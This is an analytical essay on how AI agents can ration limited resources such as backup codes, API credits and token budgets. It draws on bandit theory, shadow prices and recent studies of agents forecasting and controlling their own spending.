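For an agent, waiting may reveal that the owner has found the phone or that the report can wait until morning. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. But agents often get information only by spending. For example, an agent can find out how good a paid search service is only by paying for some searches, so spending early is also valuable for what it teaches the agent.

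### Learning what a unit is worth

*Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) studies learning with limited resources. In a standard bandit problem, named after slot machines, a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose average rewards are unknown. Trying an arm reveals something about its rewards but uses up a turn that could have gone to a better arm. The knapsack is the limited stock that the choices draw on.

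The model has m arms, d resources and T rounds, and the learner knows T in advance. In each round the learner picks an arm, then sees a reward between 0 and 1 and the amount of each resource the arm consumed, also between 0 and 1. Each arm's results come from a fixed probability distribution that the learner doesn't know. Every resource i has a budget Bᵢ, and time counts as one of the resources. The process stops as soon as total consumption of any resource exceeds its budget, even if plenty of the others remain. Most agents face a less strict limit, since an agent that has run out of backup codes can still do work that needs no login.

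The best policy usually mixes arms. In an example from Badanidiyuru and colleagues, each of d arms earns 1 per use and consumes one unit of a different resource, with B units of each resource available. Using only one arm earns B before the process stops, while rotating among all of them earns d times as much.

Calculating the best possible policy exactly is very hard even for someone who knows all the distributions, so the paper compares its algorithms with a simpler upper limit. Let r(x) be the average reward of arm x, cᵢ(x) its average consumption of resource i, and ξₓ the number of times the learner uses it, with fractions allowed. The upper limit, OPT_LP, is the solution of a linear program:

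maximise Σₓ ξₓ r(x), subject to Σₓ ξₓ cᵢ(x) ≤ Bᵢ for every resource i, with every ξₓ ≥ 0

Suppose an agent has 30 search credits and 100 rounds, each allowing one search. A search succeeds 90% of the time with a credit and 50% of the time without one. The best plan is to use a credit in 30 rounds and search without one in the other 70, for 27 + 35 = 62 expected successes. One more credit would raise one search's chance of success from 50% to 90%, so the shadow price of a credit is 0.4 successes. One more round would allow another search without a credit, so the shadow price of a round is 0.5. At these prices the whole stock is worth 30 × 0.4 + 100 × 0.5 = 62, the same as the plan's expected successes. This equality is a general property of linear programs. The shadow prices solve a second linear program, called the dual, which minimizes the total value of the stock while ensuring that no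 option yields more than the value of the resources it uses.

A learner that doesn't know the 90% and 50% success rates can't solve this program at the start. The algorithm PrimalDualBwK estimates the success rates and the prices together, after rescaling the resources so that all have the same budget B.

1. Use each arm once, and set the price of every resource to 1.
2. For each arm, estimate the reward at the top of its plausible range and the consumption at the bottom. The ranges narrow as the arm gets more use, so this optimism favours arms the learner knows little about.
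3. Multiply each arm's estimated consumption by the current prices to get its cost.
4. Use the arm with the highest ratio of estimated reward to cost.
5. Multiply the price of each resource by (1 + ε) raised to the power of the chosen arm's estimated consumption, where ε = √(ln d / B).
6. Return to step 2, and stop when a resource runs out.

In the search example, B is 30 and d is 2, so ε is about 0.15. Once the agent knows what each search consumes, a paid search raises the price of credits by about 15% and the price of time by about 4%. A free search raises only the price of time. If the agent relies heavily on paid searches, the price of credits climbs and the free service becomes more attractive.

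The paper measures performance by regret, the gap between the expected reward of the best policy for someone who knows the distributions (OPT) and the reward the algorithm earns. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the regret is at most

√(m × OPT) + OPT × √(m / B)

Badanidiyuru and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (Brantley, Dudík and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach to tasks of several steps, which are closer to what an agent does because each action also changes the situation the learner faces next.

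### When the stock can refill

Waiting can help if the stock refills. In *Non-monotonic Resource Utilization in the Bandits with Knapsacks Problem*, Kumar and Kleinberg (2022) let resources rise as well as fall. When a resource runs out, the learner must choose a "null arm", which earns nothing but on average adds to every resource, whereas in the standard problem the process stops.

For a single resource, the ControlBudget policy keeps a reserve of c × log(T − t), where t is the current round and T is the total number of rounds. The agent waits or uses an arm that replenishes the resource when the stock is below this reserve, and can choose the arm that spends it when the stock is above. The reserve shrinks to almost nothing by the end, so little is wasted. If the agent knows the distributions, its total regret stays below a constant however long the process lasts. If it has to learn them,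 its regret grows only with the logarithm of T.

The guarantee doesn't require a large starting stock, but the reserve can be large. The proof requires c to be at least 6, so the reserve is about 28 units with 100 rounds left and about 14 with ten rounds left. An agent with ten units would spend nothing until about five rounds before the end unless it could build up its stock first. For an API quota that refills hourly, the null arm is waiting, but waiting doesn't produce backup codes, so the agent would have to ask the owner for a new list.

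Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with Replenishable Knapsacks*, drop the assumption of stable distributions and allow any sequence of rewards and costs, even one designed to hurt the learner. Let ρ be the starting budget per round and β the least that waiting restores in a round. Over a long process, their method earns at least about (β + ρ) / (1 + β) of what the best single action would have earned with no budget limit. With a starting budget of one unit for every ten rounds, the guarantee is 10% without refills and 18% if waiting restores a tenth of a unit per round.

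An owner may also release money gradually, say $10 a day, and not let the agent spend it early. *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks* (Elumar, Tekin and Yağan, 2025) studies limits of this kind, where cumulative spending must stay within the allowance at every round. Its algorithm aims to spend slightly less than the allowance, saving the difference for expensive actions, and skips a round if spending could break the limit. It doesn't require the number of rounds in advance.

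### Why ten codes are too few

These guarantees become useful over many rounds, and an agent with ten backup codes doesn't have many. Suppose there are two arms, a budget of ten, and every reward needs a code. OPT is then at most 10, and the two terms in the regret bound for PrimalDualBwK add up to at least 89% of OPT, before counting constants and logarithmic factors, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. With a budget and an OPT of 10,000, the same terms add up to about 3%.

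Distributions also have to stay the same long enough for the agent to learn them. Flajolet and Jaillet (2015), in *Logarithmic Regret Bounds for Bandits with Knapsacks*, acknowledge that in fast-moving settings such as advertising auctions, they stay the same only briefly. That is long enough for an advertiser, who makes many bids per second and so learns quickly. But ten backup codes may have to last for years, during which the owner may change jobs, phones and habits.

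Van Ryzin and Talluri justify maximising average revenue on the grounds that an airline makes the same kind of decision for many flights, so a bad result on one matters little. An owner who loses the only account holding ten years of work can't make up for it on other accounts, so for that owner the value of the last code, g(1), should be higher than a calculation of average losses would suggest.

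The basic shadow-price rule requires no learning, but the agent must be able to recognise an urgent login. If an agent with one code for three logins mistakes half of the routine ones for urgent, its expected value falls from 5.392 to about 3.81, and it loses more than 60% of its advantage over spending the code at the first chance. An agent that is keen to finish its task may well make this mistake.

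### Keeping the last codes for a person

A reserve rule is easier for the agent to follow. The agent may spend codes freely until R are left, and after that a person has to release each one. In the example with two codes and three logins, let R be 1. The agent uses the first code on the first login, regardless of its value, and gains 2.8 on average. If the person then decides as well as possible, the second code adds 4.24, for a total of 7.04. The optimal rule earns 7.328 and spending both codes at once earns 5.6, so the reserve rule achieves 83% of the possible improvement over spending both at once, without requiring the agent to estimate anything.

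Airline practice offers some support for crude rules. Most airlines use approximations to the optimal formula, and van Ryzin and Talluri cite studies in which one popular approximation came within 0.5% of the best possible revenue. The two also describe systems that handle routine bookings automatically and alert human analysts to unusual ones.

The weakness of this approach is that the person may not answer. If the login fails whenever a request goes unanswered, the reserve in the example beats free spending only if the person answers at least 63% of the time. An owner who is often out of reach could name a deputy or tell the agent in advance which emergencies justify using a reserved code.

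The owner can use Littlewood's reasoning to estimate how many codes to reserve. The yth code is worth reserving if the loss it would prevent, multiplied by the probability that the owner will need at least y codes, exceeds the value of a routine login. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the owner will need at least one code and a 0.5% chance of needing two. If being locked out would be as bad as losing 100 routine logins, the first reserved code is worth 5 logins and the second 0.5, so the owner should keep one. If it would be as bad as losing 1,000, the codes are worth 50 and 5 logins, so both are worth keeping. These probabilities are guesses, but the decision doesn't depend much on them. In the second case, the first code would be worth reserving even if the 5% were 1%.

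After an emergency uses up a reserved code, the reserve should go back to its old size, R, because losing a phone in March doesn't make the owner less likely to lose another in October. To restore it, the agent has to give up one of its own codes or the owner has to print a new list. Airlines, by contrast, usually let their reserve of seats shrink, because each business traveller who books leaves one fewer to expect.

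A fixed reserve suits backup codes because the owner still needs them after the agent's project ends. The owner can easily reserve some by giving the agent eight of the ten codes and keeping two in a drawer. The agent must not have permission to generate a new list, though, since that could cancel the reserved codes. A reserve of monthly credits should instead shrink towards zero as the reset approaches.

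## Forecasting how much a task will need

The shadow price of a backup code depends on how many logins remain, which the agent usually has to estimate. The agent also uses this estimate to decide whether to ration what it has, ask for more while there is still time, or give up. An agent with $100 that expects to need $80 has no reason to ask for more. If the task needs $130, the owner finds out only when the money is gone, and must then either pay another $30 or write off the $100. With a good forecast, the owner could have turned down the job before spending anything.

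### Guesses made before the work begins

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to forecast their own token use on 500 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs reported on GitHub. The models could inspect the code before answering but not repair it. The correlation between forecast and actual use never exceeded 0.39, and every model tended to underestimate. GPT-5.2's forecasts used less than 6% as many tokens as the work itself, but two older Claude models used more than twice as many tokens to forecast a task as to do it.

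Some of this error is unavoidable because a model can take different routes through the same problem. When each model attempted each problem four times, the highest token count was about twice the lowest on average, and up to 30 times the lowest in extreme cases. Human judgements of difficulty predicted token use poorly. About 7% of the problems that experts expected a programmer to fix within 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem expected to take over an hour.

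Token use is also hard to forecast because an agent rereads its history at every call, so an estimate that counts steps but ignores the rereading will be far too low. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) builds a forecasting method around this effect. Suppose the first call reads 10,000 tokens and each call adds 2,000 to the history. Twenty calls then read 580,000 tokens in total, and forty calls read 1.96 million, more than three times as many.

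### A new forecast at every step

In *BAGEN*, Lin and colleagues ask for a new forecast after every turn. The agent first works through a task without a cap while the researchers log what it uses. They then replay the log up to each turn and ask the same model how much more it will need. The model must give a lower and an upper figure or declare the task impossible. It sees what it has used so far and the limit it is supposed to meet, but nothing that happened later. Because the forecasts are made afterwards, the tokens they use don't add to the task's total.

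If the run eventually succeeded, an interval from L to H earns

score = max(0, 1 − (H − L) / R) if R lies between L and H, and 0 otherwise

where R is what the agent really went on to spend. Suppose R is 1,000 tokens. A forecast of 800 to 1,100 is 300 tokens wide and scores 0.7. A forecast of 500 to 1,400 also contains the truth but scores only 0.1 because it is so wide. A forecast of 600 to 900 scores zero, as does "impossible".

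The test has no target confidence level, so a low hit rate does not by itself show overconfidence. If R were equally likely to fall anywhere between 500 and 1,500, the interval with the best expected score would run from about 960 to 1,500 and would miss almost half the time. That interval is at the top of the range, so the formula gives a model no reason to guess low.

Lin and colleagues tested five models in four environments. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, had a limit of 2,500 tokens. Search-R1, which poses questions that may take several searches, had a limit of 3,500. The other two were SWE-bench and the warehouse simulation, which has three separate limits. A warehouse run has no natural point of success, so the researchers paired each run with a cash target and a set of limits, choosing both so that half the runs met them.

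The first figure in the table is the percentage of tasks the model completed. The second is the percentage of its intervals on successful runs that contained the true value. Only the second figure is available for the warehouse.

| Model | SWE-bench | Search-R1 | Sokoban | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9 / 30.3 | 75.8 / 23.1 | 56.2 / 46.4 | 35.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8 / 22.3 | 71.1 / 36.5 | 51.6 / 45.1 | 17.3 |
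| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8 / 23.2 | 53.9 / 20.7 | 39.1 / 8.8 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8 / 44.3 | 68.0 / 21.4 | 35.2 / 36.0 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.3 / 6.5 | 35.2 / 0.0 | 7.0 / 10.8 | 17.3 |

In all twenty combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated the remaining need more often than they overestimated it. This held at every stage of the runs, and weaker models were more optimistic than stronger ones. Rereading can't explain the bias here, because the study counts only new tokens. The models ran with reasoning set to low or switched off, so they might forecast better with more reasoning.

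Lin and colleagues conclude that being good at a task and being good at forecasting how many resources it will need are separate abilities, citing a correlation of about 0.35. They give that figure for every pairing of three measures: task success, interval hit rate, and feasibility prediction (telling runs that will succeed from runs that won't). Their published results match it only for hit rate and feasibility prediction. Across the 15 combinations that have a success rate, task success correlates at about 0.44 with hit rate and 0.45 with feasibility prediction. With so few data points, correlations of that size are compatible with anything from no relation to a strong one, so whether better agents generally forecast better remains open. They don't always do so, since Opus completed more Search-R1 tasks than Sonnet but gave worse intervals.

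### Recognising failure in time

After using 60% of the budget on runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time. Their predictions changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when little of the budget was left to save.

Bai and colleagues found a similar pattern in models' token use. All eight models solved 230 of the SWE-bench problems and all eight failed on another 100. They generally used more tokens on the problems they all failed. The difference was under half a million tokens per problem for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but about two million for Kimi K2. Harder problems deserve more effort up to a point, but the attempts that used more tokens also included more repeated viewing and editing of the same files.

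Late warnings can still be useful. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run the first time the model answered "impossible" would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Whether that is a good bargain depends on what a success is worth. Suppose 60 of 100 equally expensive runs succeed. Saving 64% on the 40 failures frees the cost of about 26 runs. If the policy also loses 4.2 successes, it is worthwhile only when a success is worth less than about six times the cost of a run. Saving a few dollars of tokens is probably not worth the risk of losing a bug fix that would save a programmer's afternoon. An agent can avoid this dilemma by asking its owner whether to continue when the forecast is "impossible".

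The savings also vary greatly by environment. For GPT-5.2, the model with the largest overall saving, stopping early saved nothing on Search-R1, 20% on SWE-bench, 31% on Sokoban and 91% in the warehouse. The researchers constructed the impossible warehouse cases, and some required up to twice the cash the run had made, which is easier to spot than a bug fix that is gradually failing. The warehouse also produced 176 of GPT-5.2's 183 false alarms. On SWE-bench, stopping early never ended a run that would have succeeded, for any of the five models. The calculation leaves out the tokens the forecasts would use.

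### Training a better forecaster

Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make forecasts for a simpler version of Sokoban. Training on examples with correct answers raised its accuracy from 25.5% to about 90% at telling possible cases from impossible ones. Half the test cases were possible, so the original score was worse than guessing. The researchers think the model mainly had to learn the answer format.

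Intervals were harder to learn. The untrained model's intervals contained the truth 10.5% of the time. Training on examples and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, raised this to at most 47%, and the midpoint of a typical interval was off by 28%. Models trained to give very wide intervals covered up to 97% of cases, but an interval of about 2,000 tokens is of little use when the limit is 2,500. Training on warehouse costs produced 78.5% coverage. These skills transferred badly, with forecasters keeping only 17% to 36% of their score in a different environment.

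Conventional statistical models can also forecast how much a task will need. Ouyang and colleagues trained one on logs of past runs and compared its forecasts with the agent's own. Both had to give intervals that would contain the true value 90% of the time. At the start of a task, the agent's intervals contained it 52.7% of the time and the statistical model's 82.0%. After completed calls, these rates were 77.0% and 91.2%. The agent's results are clearer evidence of overconfidence than the hit rates in *BAGEN*, because the agent had a stated confidence level to meet. The statistical model's opening intervals were more than twice as wide as the agent's, so much of its advantage came from allowing for more uncertainty.

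The method's forecasts take about 33 milliseconds per run and need no further calls to a language model. In a replay of 288 recorded runs, using the forecasts to decide when to stop took 21.3% fewer tokens than using a fixed limit, and the same share of runs reached their recorded end. The replay didn't measure whether those runs had solved their problems. The method also needs examples of the kind of task it forecasts. On unfamiliar kinds of task, the errors in its forecasts after completed calls were 47% larger than those in the agent's own forecasts, but with 20 example tasks to learn from, they were 15% smaller.

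### Choosing which calls to pay for

To ration well, an agent also has to judge how much each call would help. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) measured this by giving seven models six sets of questions, three suited to web search and three to a calculator. Each model answered every question with the tool unavailable, with it required, and with it optional. The value of a call is the score with the tool required minus the score without it, and the threshold rule compares this value with the shadow price.

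The models often misjudged whether they needed to search. On one set of short factual questions, GPT-5.5 scored 65% without searching and 57% when it had to search every time. Given the choice, it searched on 49% of the questions and scored 66%. If it had searched only when searching helped, it would have searched on 11% and scored 76%, so more than three-quarters of its searches made no difference or did harm.

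For the budget test, Wu and colleagues told six smaller, openly available models that they had $10,000 for 500 questions. The prompt gave the price of a search and the number of questions answered and searches made so far. In one version, it also gave the number of searches the model could still afford. The limit was advisory, so models could exceed it.

Most models searched less as the price rose, but they systematically exceeded the budget. One version of Qwen3 came closest to staying within it. Gemma 3 and another version of Qwen3 often overspent even at more than $50 a search, when the budget covered searches for fewer than 200 of the 500 questions. No model kept its searching under control when the prompt left out the number of searches remaining. Calculating that number takes one subtraction and one division, so a developer can easily have ordinary software do it and add the result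 to the prompt.

The models' searches also matched poorly with the questions where searching helped most, and the match worsened as the budget grew. This comparison is harsh because those questions were identified in hindsight from all 500, while the models saw one question at a time. A multiplication test is fairer. One Qwen3 model got 42% of the products right alone and all of them with a calculator, which it requested on 97% of the problems. If it had been cut off after using the calculator on 40% of the problems, it would have scored 66%, about the same as if it had chosen problems at random. When a small classifier instead used the model's internal activity to rank all the problems in advance, the score reached 82%, the most possible with that many calls. The model's internal activity therefore contained information about which problems it would get wrong that its requests did not reflect.

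### From tokens to backup codes and money

Most of this evidence concerns tokens, and *BAGEN* measures actual use in agents working without a cap, which may use more than the task needs. An agent with a real limit might read fewer files or find a shorter route, so a forecast that is too low for an uncapped agent could be about right for a capped one. A limit could also increase use, since an agent that skips a check to save tokens may have to redo the work.

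The warehouse comes closest to real money. Lin and colleagues compared the models' forecasts there with a simple projection:

remaining cost = (spending so far / turns so far) × total turns − spending so far

If the agent has spent $120,000 in four of 12 turns, projecting the same rate over the remaining eight gives another $240,000. The models beat this method on storage space in most comparisons, especially early in a run, but on dollars the projection was often just as good. The owner may therefore not need a language model to forecast a steady expense with a known end date. Before the first turn there is no spending to project, and the models did badly too. Opus and Sonnet got the same score on feasibility as a model that gives every case the same answer.

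Backup codes are easier to forecast in one respect, because each login uses one code however long the agent's history has grown. An agent that signs in every Monday can count the Mondays left. Its forecast will still be wrong if the website starts ending sessions early or the owner extends the project. None of these experiments tested forecasts of such small numbers, and the scoring formula would have to change to handle them. If an agent needs one more code and forecasts "one or two", the interval is as wide as the true answer and scores zero.

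The experiments also cover only the agent's own needs, so the agent still has to account for the owner's future needs separately, by keeping a reserve or assigning a value to leftover codes.

### What optimism does to a spending decision

An agent that overestimates its chance of success will overvalue a login. Suppose an agent has one code for three logins, with the shadow price of 4.24 from the earlier example, and the current login is worth 10 if the task succeeds. If the agent puts the chance of success at 90%, it values the login at 9 and spends the code. If the real chance is 30%, the login is worth 3 and the agent should save the code.

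An agent that underestimates its remaining need sets the shadow price too low. In the earlier example with two codes and three logins, an agent that counts correctly has an expected total of 7.328. Suppose instead that it always thinks there is one login fewer than there is. At the first login, it believes it has enough codes for every login, so it uses one whatever the login is worth. At the second, it believes this is the last login and uses the other. Its expected total is 5.6, so miscounting by one login removes the whole benefit of rationing. If it corrects its count after the first login, its expected total is 7.04.

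An agent that always counts one login too many can expect 6.432, about half the loss. It also finishes with 0.9 unused codes on average, while the agent that counts correctly uses every code. If a leftover code is worth more to the owner than one routine login, the agent that overcounts does better overall than the one that counts correctly.

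## Planning within a fixed budget

An agent that forecasts its needs badly can still plan around a limit if ordinary software tracks how much it has used. Several methods build on this idea, from adding a few lines of text to using a separate model to check each purchase before the agent makes it. Nearly all of them give every task its own budget, which suits benchmarks better than it suits a supply shared across tasks, such as an owner's ten backup codes.

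### Showing the agent what is left

Budget Tracker, which Liu and colleagues introduced for search agents, needs no training. After every tool call, it adds a line to the agent's context with the number of searches and page visits used and the number remaining. The agent starts with instructions on how to respond. With at least 70% of a budget left, it should send three to five varied queries at once. Between 10% and 30%, it should send one precise query, and below 10% it should make only essential tool calls.

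Liu and colleagues tested this on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 difficult web-research questions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the tracker and a budget of 10 calls per tool, the agent answered 12.8% correctly at 6.8 cents a question. A plain agent allowed 100 calls per tool answered 12.6% at 9.9 cents, so the first setup saved about three cents a question at effectively the same accuracy. When the plain agent was also limited to 10 calls per tool, it answered 10.3% at 5.2 cents. At the same call limit, then, the tracker improved accuracy but also raised the cost per question.

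The effect was larger in programming. On the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 50 tool calls, the tracker raised Gemini 3 Flash's success rate from 36.8% to 55.4%. The agent averaged about 46 calls both with and without the tracker, so many runs must have hit the limit, and an agent without the tracker may run out of calls before it submits its fix. With a limit of 70 calls, the gap shrank to seven points, which fits that explanation.

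Telling small models how much of their budget remains may not be enough. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) gave two small Qwen3.5 models their total and remaining budget at every turn. The models still struggled to succeed within the budget until the researchers trained them with penalties for overspending.

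### Planning, checking and starting again

BATS, also by Liu and colleagues, adds a plan and a check to the tracker. The agent first sorts the clues in a question into those that can generate candidate answers and those that can only confirm one. It then keeps a checklist of steps, including failed ones, so that it doesn't pay for the same dead end twice. When it proposes an answer, a second prompt compares the answer with each clue and chooses one of three verdicts:

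- *Success*, if the answer satisfies every clue.
- *Continue*, if a few clues remain unconfirmed but the approach looks sound and the budget allows more work.
- *Pivot*, if the evidence contradicts the answer or too little budget remains to rescue the approach.

After a pivot, the agent starts a new attempt with a short summary of the old one. It also starts a new attempt after a success, and stops only when the budget for one of its tools runs out. A language model then picks the best of the verified answers.

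With 100 calls per tool, BATS scored 24.6% on BrowseComp, about twice the plain agent's score. It averaged 87 searches and cost about $1.10 a question, 11 times as much as the plain agent. When Liu and colleagues made it stop at the first verified answer, it scored 18.7%. Continuing after a verified answer can help only if that answer was wrong, so the verification step must accept a fair number of wrong answers.

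### Pricing tools that may fail

Liu and colleagues charged the same tenth of a cent for every search and page visit. In practice, tools differ in price and often return nothing useful. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, a different team, built a method called INTENT for this situation. It checks each tool call before the agent makes it:

1. The agent proposes a call and gives its reasons.
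2. A small model trained on past calls estimates ρ, the probability that the result will give the agent what it wants.
3. A second model writes an imaginary successful result. The agent continues from there, with an imaginary success at every step, until it reaches an answer. The calls it makes along the way are its plan.
4. INTENT divides the price c of each planned call by its ρ and adds up the results.
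5. It multiplies the sum by a risk factor γ and compares the product with the remaining budget B.

It allows the call if the agent can afford it now and

γ × Σ (cₖ / ρₖ) ≤ B

Otherwise it refuses, and shows the agent the planned calls with their prices and probabilities so that the agent can propose something else.

Dividing by ρ accounts for retries, because an agent whose attempts each succeed with probability ρ needs 1/ρ attempts on average to succeed. Suppose tool A costs 6 credits and works 30% of the time, while tool B costs 12 and works 80% of the time. The expected cost of a success is 6 / 0.3 = 20 credits with A and 12 / 0.8 = 15 with B, so B costs less per success despite its higher price per attempt. With 18 credits left and γ = 1, INTENT would block A and allow B. That is the right choice here, because 18 credits buy either three attempts with A, which have a 66% chance of at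 least one success, or one attempt with B, which has an 80% chance.

The experiments used γ = 0.5, and at that value INTENT would allow either tool. A value below 1 makes sense because an agent learns something from a failed attempt, so it tends to need fewer than 1/ρ attempts. Raising γ lowers both spending and the share of tasks solved.

Liu, Tian and colleagues describe an agent that had 50 credits to collect Google's financial statements. It first proposed a cash-flow tool that cost 38 credits and had an estimated 35% chance of working. The expected cost was about 109 credits, or 121 with the next planned call. INTENT blocked the call because even half of 121 exceeds the budget. It also blocked a 7-credit tool with a 2% chance of working. The agent then found a 9-credit tool that worked and bought the other two statements for 11 and 23 credits, spending 43 in total. Another agent, which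 had the same prices and a running total in its prompt but no INTENT, bought the 38-credit data first and finished 11 credits over budget.

The full test used 765 tasks, each with a budget of 50 credits and tools priced at random between 5 and 50. A task counted as solved only if the agent stayed within budget.

| Method | GPT-4.1 mini: solved | Within budget | GPT-5 nano: solved | Within budget |
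|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices and running total in the prompt | 30.9% | 67.2% | 48.5% | 87.6% |
| BATS with a hard cap | 53.0% | 100% | 52.8% | 100% |
| INTENT | 63.8% | 100% | 76.0% | 100% |

Any method that blocks calls the agent can't afford will stay within budget, so INTENT's achievement is the number of tasks it solved. It used about three times as many tokens as the agent with prices in its prompt, and the 50-credit budget doesn't cover the price of tokens. The extra tokens are worth buying when the tools are expensive, but not when they cost a tenth of a cent.

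A developer may not need every part of the method. When the researchers replaced the probability model with each tool's past success rate, GPT-4.1 mini still solved 62.7% of the tasks. When they checked only the next call instead of looking further ahead, it solved 60.2%.

### Narrowing the search as the budget shrinks

Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, let an agent explore several lines of research as branches of a tree, a method they call the Budget-Aware Value Tree. After each step, the same language model acts as a critic and scores how much progress the step made. The chance that the agent extends a branch with value V is proportional to

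V^(1/r)

where r is the share of the budget that remains, for tool calls or tokens, whichever is lower. Suppose two branches have values of 0.8 and 0.4. With the full budget, the agent picks the better one 67% of the time. With half the budget left it does so 80% of the time, and with a tenth left 99.9% of the time.

On four sets of questions that require several searches, the open model GPT-OSS-20B averaged 33.8% with five tool calls. The comparison method, which runs independent attempts and takes a majority vote, needed 20 calls to reach 33.4%. With ten calls, the exponent alone raised the average from 30.9% to 38.8%.

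### Investing in reusable tools

An agent that writes a reusable script does the work once and benefits each time the same kind of problem returns. *ALLOCBENCH* (Wang and Xu, 2026) tests whether models choose sensibly when to write one. The agent meets 60 maths problems of eight types, one at a time, and may write only three scripts. A script solves the current problem and every later one of its type. Three types make up about 85% of the problems, but the agent doesn't know which, or even that there are three. In simulations, writing a script the second time a type appeared solved 43.0 problems on average, while writing one the first time solved 34.6.

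Wang and Xu gave models the same sequences in four forms. In the most abstract form, the agent draws coloured balls and may keep three colours. The table shows the percentage of each model's commitments that it made the first time a type appeared.

| Model | Coloured balls | Maths problems, no code | Code required but not tested | Working scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 33 | 99 | 100 |
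| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 | 0 | 92 | 99 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15 | 29 | 85 | 88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 0 | 39 | 100 |

All four models usually waited in the ball game but almost never when they had to build working scripts. Wang and Xu suspect the cause is training on coding problems, which are unrelated and individually rewarded, so saving for later never helps. They didn't test this explanation. They trained a smaller Qwen model on the ball game, and the rate at which it committed at first sight fell from 74% to 6%, but the training made no clear difference when maths problems replaced the balls.

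The result is stronger evidence of inconsistency than of bad judgement. Wang and Xu calculate that if the agent treats every mix of frequencies as equally likely, waiting earns 37.0 points and committing at once earns 36.7. Committing at once is therefore reasonable for an agent that knows nothing about the design. It does badly here because the researchers made three types common and put a rare one near the start of every sequence. The GPT models also ran with reasoning switched off. But if a model waits in one version and not in another, a developer can't infer from its answers about an abstract budget how it will spend a real one. For example, an agent that can explain why backup codes should be saved might still use one in the middle of a login.

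Wang and Xu suggest letting one agent decide when to invest and another do the building. An owner could similarly separate the decision to use a backup code from the job of logging in.

### Anthropic's task budgets

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a beta feature that developers can turn on for the company's newest Claude models. The developer sets an advisory limit of at least 20,000 tokens, and the model receives an updated count of what remains as it works.

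The countdown includes the model's reasoning, tool calls and written answers, and the tool results it reads, each counted once. In Anthropic's example, the budget is 100,000 tokens. The model uses 5,000 to reason and call a tool, reads a result of 2,800, uses another 4,000, reads a second result of 1,200 and writes a report of 6,000. The total is 19,000, which leaves 81,000. The developer's program resends the whole conversation with each request, but the countdown ignores the repeats, so the developer can be billed for many more tokens than the countdown records.

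As the count runs down, the model should bring its work to a close, for example by summarising its findings or reporting its progress, so that it doesn't stop halfway through an action. It may exceed the budget if interrupting an action would be more disruptive than completing it, which is sensible when an agent has moved half the records in a database. A separate setting, max_tokens, cuts the model off, but it limits each request, not the whole task. A task of 20 requests with a maximum of 128,000 tokens each could still produce 2.56 million tokens.

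Anthropic advises developers to measure how much their tasks use without a budget, then start with a budget large enough for 99 out of 100 tasks. At that level, the countdown guards against the rare runaway task but does little to ration the others. Each new user message starts a fresh budget, so the model can't save anything for the next request.

### When the stock has to last

An agent with a budget for a single task has no reason to leave any of it unspent. Budget Tracker's message ends with an instruction to "make the best use of the available resources". In one experiment, whenever the agent tried to finish, Liu and colleagues reminded it that calls remained and told it to search more. *BOSS* (2026), a method for reasoning problems, can spend the rest of each question's token budget comparing the answers it already has. Even *PORA* (2026), whose controller chooses at each step whether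 to preserve or spend the budget, saves only for later steps of the same task.

This is reasonable in a benchmark, where nothing comes after the question, but it can be very wasteful when questions share a stock of searches. At the rates Liu and colleagues measured, BATS would use a month's 1,000 SerpApi searches on 11 questions and get about three right. The agent with the tracker and a budget of 10 would answer 117 questions and get about 15 right. But if the owner has only 11 questions that month, BATS is the better choice, because it would get about three right and the other agent would get one or two.

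BATS uses about 79 more searches per question than the agent with the tracker and raises the chance of a correct answer by 11.8 percentage points, or one extra correct answer per 670 additional searches. The agent with the tracker gets one correct answer per 66 searches. As long as new questions are waiting, the shadow price of a search is what it would yield on one of them, which is about ten times what BATS gets from each additional search.

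Each method would need a different change to work with a shared stock.

| Method | What happens to unspent units | Change for a shared stock |
|---|---|---|
| Budget Tracker | They lapse when the task ends | Show the whole stock, the number of tasks to come and the current price of a unit |
| BATS | They pay for more attempts, even after a verified answer | Start another attempt only if the expected gain exceeds the price of its calls |
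| INTENT | The check gives them no value | Charge the shadow price for each unit and compare the plan with the value of the task |
| Budget-Aware Value Tree | They generally pay for more searching until the limit | Stop when the best branch promises less than the price of the next call |
| Anthropic's task budgets | They lapse with the user's next message | Set each task's total from a central count of the stock |

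Budget Tracker would also need new instructions. The current ones recommend broad exploration when an agent's budget is "high", as it would be with nine of ten backup codes left.

INTENT needs the most thought because it checks only whether a plan fits the budget. Let v be what the task is worth, nₖ the number of units of the stock that planned call k is likely to use, and λ the shadow price of a unit. The agent should go ahead only if

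v > Σ (cₖ / ρₖ + λ × nₖ)

with everything in the same currency. Suppose a job is worth 5, the website often ends the session early so that the agent needs two codes on average, and each code has a shadow price of 3. Using a code costs no money, so the job costs 6 in all and the agent should decline it. INTENT in its present form would treat the codes as free, or, if the owner gave the agent a budget of five codes, would see that two fit within five and allow the login. For codes, nₖ is also different from 1/ρₖ, because a mistyped code remains usable.

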